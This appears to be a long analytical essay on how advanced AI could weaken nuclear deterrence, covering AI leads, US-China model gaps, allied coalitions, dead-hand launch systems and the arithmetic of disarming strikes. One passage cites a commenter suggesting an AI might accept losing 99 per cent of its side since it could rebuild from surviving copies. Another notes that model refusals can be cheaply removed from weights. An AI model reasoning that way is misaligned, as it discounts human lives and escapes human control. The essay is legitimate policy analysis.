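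Another idea is a switch that would automatically cut power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, which would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A switch that needed no vote would be harder to evade but more dangerous, because a rival could disarm the United States by faking the evidence. "Active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, have the opposite weakness, because a rival might hide its attack from their sensors. They also would not reassure anyone if the United States still had plenty of ordinary weapons.

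Delaney also considered an AI that refused to help with conquest. It would avoid some of these problems, but developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and someone with access to the weights can remove the refusals cheaply. A rival would also have to check that there was no secret second model. Even an obedient, peaceful AI might invent something that other people could turn into a weapon.

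### What if the rival keeps improving?

The anonymous reviewer thinks self-improving AI is Rideout's greatest weakness, because a state could survive the first blow and still, while it recovered, fall too far behind to catch up.

Suppose two states are equal until one loses half of its AI capability in an attack. If both then double their capability every year, the attacker remains twice as capable. But if the attacker's lead helps it double every six months while the victim still takes a year, the attacker is sixteen times as capable after three years, and the victim could not close that gap by rebuilding the data centres it lost.

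Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. An AI may propose a new drug or missile in an afternoon, but people still have to test it and build factories to make it. He thinks leaders will see this and feel less tempted to attack. In February 2026 he reported that most accounts of official Chinese thinking described a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. He concedes that a single decisive threshold, if one appeared, could change their minds.

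According to the review, RAND's Rideout paper makes a similar case and adds that followers may catch up quickly. The leader may also damage itself. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent accidents as countries put AI into complicated systems, and argues that a slower country that handles them better could overtake the leader. For example, a leader that gained 100 from AI but lost half of it to accidents would have 50 left, while a follower that gained 70 and lost a fifth would have 56. However, Jackson's argument is mainly about accidents and misuse, and would not apply if a rival could turn an early lead into conquest.

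Reassurance may not need to be permanent either. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up or gain some other advantage, so a promise that held for a few years could be enough. But this answer, like the others, depends on the gap closing eventually. If AI improves itself so quickly that the gap keeps widening, resilience and temporary promises only postpone the problem.

A hidden nuclear missile does not have to keep up with the attacker's AI in the same way. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence can hold even against a rival with far better AI, a state that fears falling behind would deter an attack better by protecting its missiles and launch orders than by burying another data centre.

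## If AI weakened deterrence, would the number of powers matter again?

AI might leave a state's ability to retaliate intact, weaken it, or let a rival remove it. Other powers would be useful in each case, but for different reasons.

### If retaliation still works

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the country that wins the race to AGI will not "rule the world" as long as its rivals can still destroy it. They doubt that AGI could easily disable nuclear arsenals, partly because nuclear weapons are simple enough that the first ones contained no computers.

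The winner could still expect to win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposite sides and, by convention, neither use nuclear weapons nor threaten to. If China won the race, the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and might lose a conventional war there. China still could not invade the United States. Goldstein and Salib therefore think that AGI might cause many more wars without making all-out nuclear war much more likely.

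This is Snyder's stability-instability paradox with one side far stronger than the other. The number of AI powers would matter a great deal to the countries where these wars took place. If only one state could build the best military AI, a country it threatened could not buy comparable drones or cyber defences anywhere. A second AI power could supply them, as Western countries supplied Ukraine, and a third would give the threatened country an alternative if the second asked too much.

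A nuclear state could also lose its position without being attacked. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, describes a leading state that makes one demand after another, none worth a nuclear war. If each concession took away 5 per cent of what the weaker state had left, it would keep about 60 per cent after ten. But the leading state would have trouble predicting which demand would make the weaker state escalate, because a leader's decision may depend on domestic politics or personal honour.

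### Who is most exposed to an American lead?

The same essay ranks America's nuclear rivals by how hard they would be to overpower with superior AI, with China first, then Russia, then the smaller nuclear states. Russia has far more warheads than China, but the essay puts China first because it treats deterrence mainly as a way to gain time, and China has the AI industry to use that time to protect its forces in new ways.

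Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. According to the essay, Russia's economy and weapons will become obsolete unless another country, such as China, supplies it with computing power and advanced models. The smaller nuclear states have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and they often depend heavily on trade with a great power. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

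North Korea is also a reason to doubt the ranking. It has been far poorer and technologically weaker than its enemies for decades, yet none of them has conquered it or taken away its weapons. Economic decline can reduce a state's influence abroad long before it threatens the state's survival. The Soviet collapse, which the essay uses as a precedent, had political causes that a poorer but more tightly controlled state may avoid.

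The ranking suggests that alliances might matter more if AI weakened deterrence. In Waltz's account, the superpowers barely needed their allies' nuclear forces. But Russia has more warheads than China and weaker AI, so it might need China's AI to keep its own nuclear force secure.

### How large is the lead?

China's place in the ranking depends on how closely it follows the United States in AI. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind.

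Test scores can make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put the difference at about 3 per cent in October. These figures may be consistent with an eight-month gap, because when models all do well on a test, their scores can't differ by much.

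In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 did much worse at cyberattacks, which matter more for attacking a nuclear command system. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. CAISI based its estimate of K3's cyber ability on only 41 tasks. If each task was pass or fail, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, much smaller than the 44-point difference.

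The lead may also be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the output of another).

Even a nine-month gap is short compared with the two to five years that Pimpale thinks an attacker would need to build submarine surveillance and missile defences. If China were nine months behind the United States, it would have AI as good as the AI that designed these systems well before the United States had finished building them. But the gap could widen once one side automates AI research. Delaney thinks chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude.

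Coates is more sceptical in a forthcoming manuscript that Patell and Guest cite, concluding that even the only state with powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold before it could accept the expected harm from retaliation. But Coates defines such an advantage strictly, as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. An advantage that lasted two years would not qualify, though that might be enough time to disarm a rival.

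### If retaliation is weaker but not gone

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their podcast interview, argues that even if AI let the United States destroy 95 per cent of a rival's warheads, the other 5 per cent could still do unacceptable damage. Russia would have about 220 warheads left and China 31, but a state that started with 50 would have two or three. Arsenal size, which Waltz thought hardly mattered above a low minimum, would then matter again, first for small nuclear powers.

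The combined size of allied arsenals could also start to matter. Suppose the attacker's missile defences can stop ten warheads, and two allies each have eight left after it attacks both. Neither ally could get a warhead through alone, but if they fired together, six would get through.

An attacker might also come to care less about the damage from retaliation. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an AI might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side because it could rebuild from surviving copies. The essay's author replies that a government whose economy no longer depended on human workers might also take more risks with its people's lives, but expects this to lead to reckless bargaining more than to deliberate nuclear war. In the earlier model, an attacker whose loss falls from 100 to 20 will accept a 5 per cent risk of retaliation, up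 from 1 per cent.

Threatened states would also act on their own. Goldstein and Salib expect that some might give more people the authority to launch, or adopt "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a coded signal to stop them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If such a system needed a daily signal and had a one-in-a-million chance of firing by mistake each day, the chance of a mistaken launch within 50 years would be 1.8 per cent. If nine states had one each, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in that time would be 15 per cent.

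Goldstein and Salib also mention a threat that no missile defence could stop. A weak state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, perhaps causing a nuclear winter. But the detonation would also kill people in countries outside the conflict, so a state that relied on this threat would give potential allies a reason to help disarm it.

### Disarming one rival or four

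By Pimpale's definition, a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can disarm all other nuclear states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Each extra rival makes that harder. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming each rival, it has an 81 per cent chance of disarming two and a 66 per cent chance of disarming four.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for how much an attacker must stand to gain. Let π be the chance that the strike prevents all retaliation, and D the damage if it does not. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, and assuming that the attacker enjoys its gain only if it escapes retaliation, the attack pays if the gain is larger than

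(1 − π) × D / π

| Rivals to disarm | Chance of disarming them all | Smallest gain that justifies the attack if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11 |
| 2 | 81% | 23 |
| 4 | 66% | 52 |
| 8 | 43% | 132 |

Disarming four rivals is also worth more than disarming one, but the gain needed to justify an attack rises faster than the number of rivals. If each disarmed rival were worth 12, an attack would be worthwhile against one rival (a gain of 12, with 11 needed) and just barely against two (24, with 23 needed), but not against four (48, with 52 needed).

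Extra rivals affect whether an attacker is deterred only if its chance of disarming each one is high, but not too high. Suppose an attacker will accept a 1 per cent risk of retaliation. If it has a 90 per cent chance of disarming each rival, one rival is enough to deter it. At 99.5 per cent, one rival is not enough, but four are, because together they pose a 2 per cent risk. At 99.9 per cent, even four rivals pose only a 0.4 per cent risk, so they do not deter it.

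These figures also assume that the attacker's successes are independent, which a breakthrough in sensing could make false. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a new sensor exposes every country's submarines, and that without it the attacker has only an even chance against each rival. The attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of disarming any one rival, but its chance of disarming all four rises from 66 to 81 per cent. But the attacker also has to divide its warheads and interceptors among its targets, so its chance against each rival may fall as the number of rivals grows.

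### Would the survivors fire for each other?

If an attacker strikes all its rivals at once, any survivor will be retaliating for an attack on itself. The attacker might therefore prefer to strike them one at a time. It could attack B and promise to leave C, D and E alone. To retaliate, those three would have to risk their own cities for a country already in ruins.

Allies could help deter an attack even if each was unlikely to retaliate. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below the attacker's gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss. With a gain of 12 and a loss of 100, that threshold is 10.7 per cent. If only B might retaliate, with a probability of 10 per cent, attacking B is worthwhile. If C, D and E would each also retaliate with a probability of 5 per cent, the risk rises to 23 per cent, and the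 attack is no longer worthwhile.

C, D and E also have a selfish reason to respond, because whoever disarmed B could disarm them too. But they could respond by hiding their forces better, without retaliating for the attack on B. An attacker that expected this would gain from the first attack but find the second harder, so having other powers around would protect later targets better than the first.

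### Can allies combine their AI?

Allies can combine AI more easily than nuclear forces. Once they share a model's weights, each can use its own copy without the others' permission. A state that leaves an alliance takes its army with it, but its former partners can keep the model it helped build.

Anyone can already download good open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A coalition that began with an open-weight model would therefore start only a few months behind, though it would depend on others continuing to publish them.

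Allies can also pool computing power, at least for running models. If the leading state has 40 units and five allies have 10 each, the allies together can run more copies of a model than the leader. Training one very large model across five countries is harder because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data, and a government that hosts the chips can seize them. States with few chips can contribute electricity or researchers.

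Pooling may help defenders most. Suppose five allies use the same software in their early-warning networks, and each can independently find 30 per cent of its flaws. Together they would find 83 per cent, and each could use the others' findings to repair its own network. They could also share ways of disguising missile launchers, but if they all used the same disguise, an attacker that learned to recognise it could find all their launchers.

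Sharing also makes leaks more likely. If each of five members had a 5 per cent chance per year of letting the weights leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 23 per cent. A leak matters less to a coalition that is behind, because the leading state already has a better model, although it could study the stolen one to find weaknesses in the coalition's defences. The leading state could lose its whole advantage through a leak, so it has more reason than its weaker rivals to keep its best AI from its own allies.

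Time is probably a bigger problem. The European Coal and Steel Community, which put its members' coal and steel industries under a common authority, had working institutions in August 1952, 27 months after France proposed it in May 1950. At the recent rate of growth, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site would increase about fourteenfold in that time. States would do better to negotiate a coalition's terms before they need one, but they may not see the need until one rival is clearly ahead.

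### Giving many states a switch

A larger number of states could be useful if several of them were able to stop a dangerous project. A proposal for deterrence by several sovereign states would extend MAIM in this way. An international body would gather most of the advanced chips at a few supervised sites, and a minority of its members, perhaps 30 per cent, could vote to shut them down remotely. States could also attack the sites as a last resort if the body fell into the wrong hands.

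Suppose there are ten members, and three votes are enough for a shutdown. If each member has an independent 50 per cent chance of voting to stop a real bid for dominance, they will stop it 95 per cent of the time. If each has a 5 per cent chance of voting for a shutdown after a false alarm, they will shut down a harmless project only about 1 per cent of the time. If one vote were enough, they would shut down the harmless project 40 per cent of the time.

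This would make sabotage more reliable and less likely to start a war. But the United States and China would have to put most of their best chips where other countries could switch them off, and the country with the larger lead would give up more. The sites would also be tempting to seize. If the host country took control of one and disabled the remote switch, the other members would have to attack or accept the host's advantage, as under ordinary MAIM.

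Under the proposal, France and Britain would take the lead, partly because they have nuclear weapons and less hostile relations with both AI powers. They would also make those weapons harder to disable, for instance by adding French land-based missiles. A state that relied only on submarines might hesitate to challenge a rival that had learned to find them.

### Does the minimum of five come back?

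Kaplan wanted at least five powers so that alliances could shift, but the odds of a successful disarming strike have no threshold at five or any other number. In the example above, each new rival reduces the attacker's chance of complete success by a tenth, whether it is the second or the eighth.

A minimum number of powers does become necessary again when allies have to overwhelm a missile defence together, but that number depends on how many warheads the defence can stop. If the attacker can stop ten warheads and each ally has four left, three allies are enough, and a fourth would allow one of them to stay out. If the attacker can stop twenty, six allies are needed.

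A state without allies can also get much of the benefit of extra powers by keeping several kinds of force. If the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each kind, one rival with four kinds is as hard to disarm as four rivals with one kind each.

There is still an advantage to having several nuclear-armed governments rather than one with several kinds of weapons. An attacker that cuts off one state's launch orders may disable all of that state's forces, but it would have to disable each of the other states' forces separately. However, governments may not fire on each other's behalf, and every new nuclear power adds possible quarrels and false alarms. A threatened state would gain more from one other power whose weapons and command system would keep working when its own failed than from three powers whose forces would fail at the same time.
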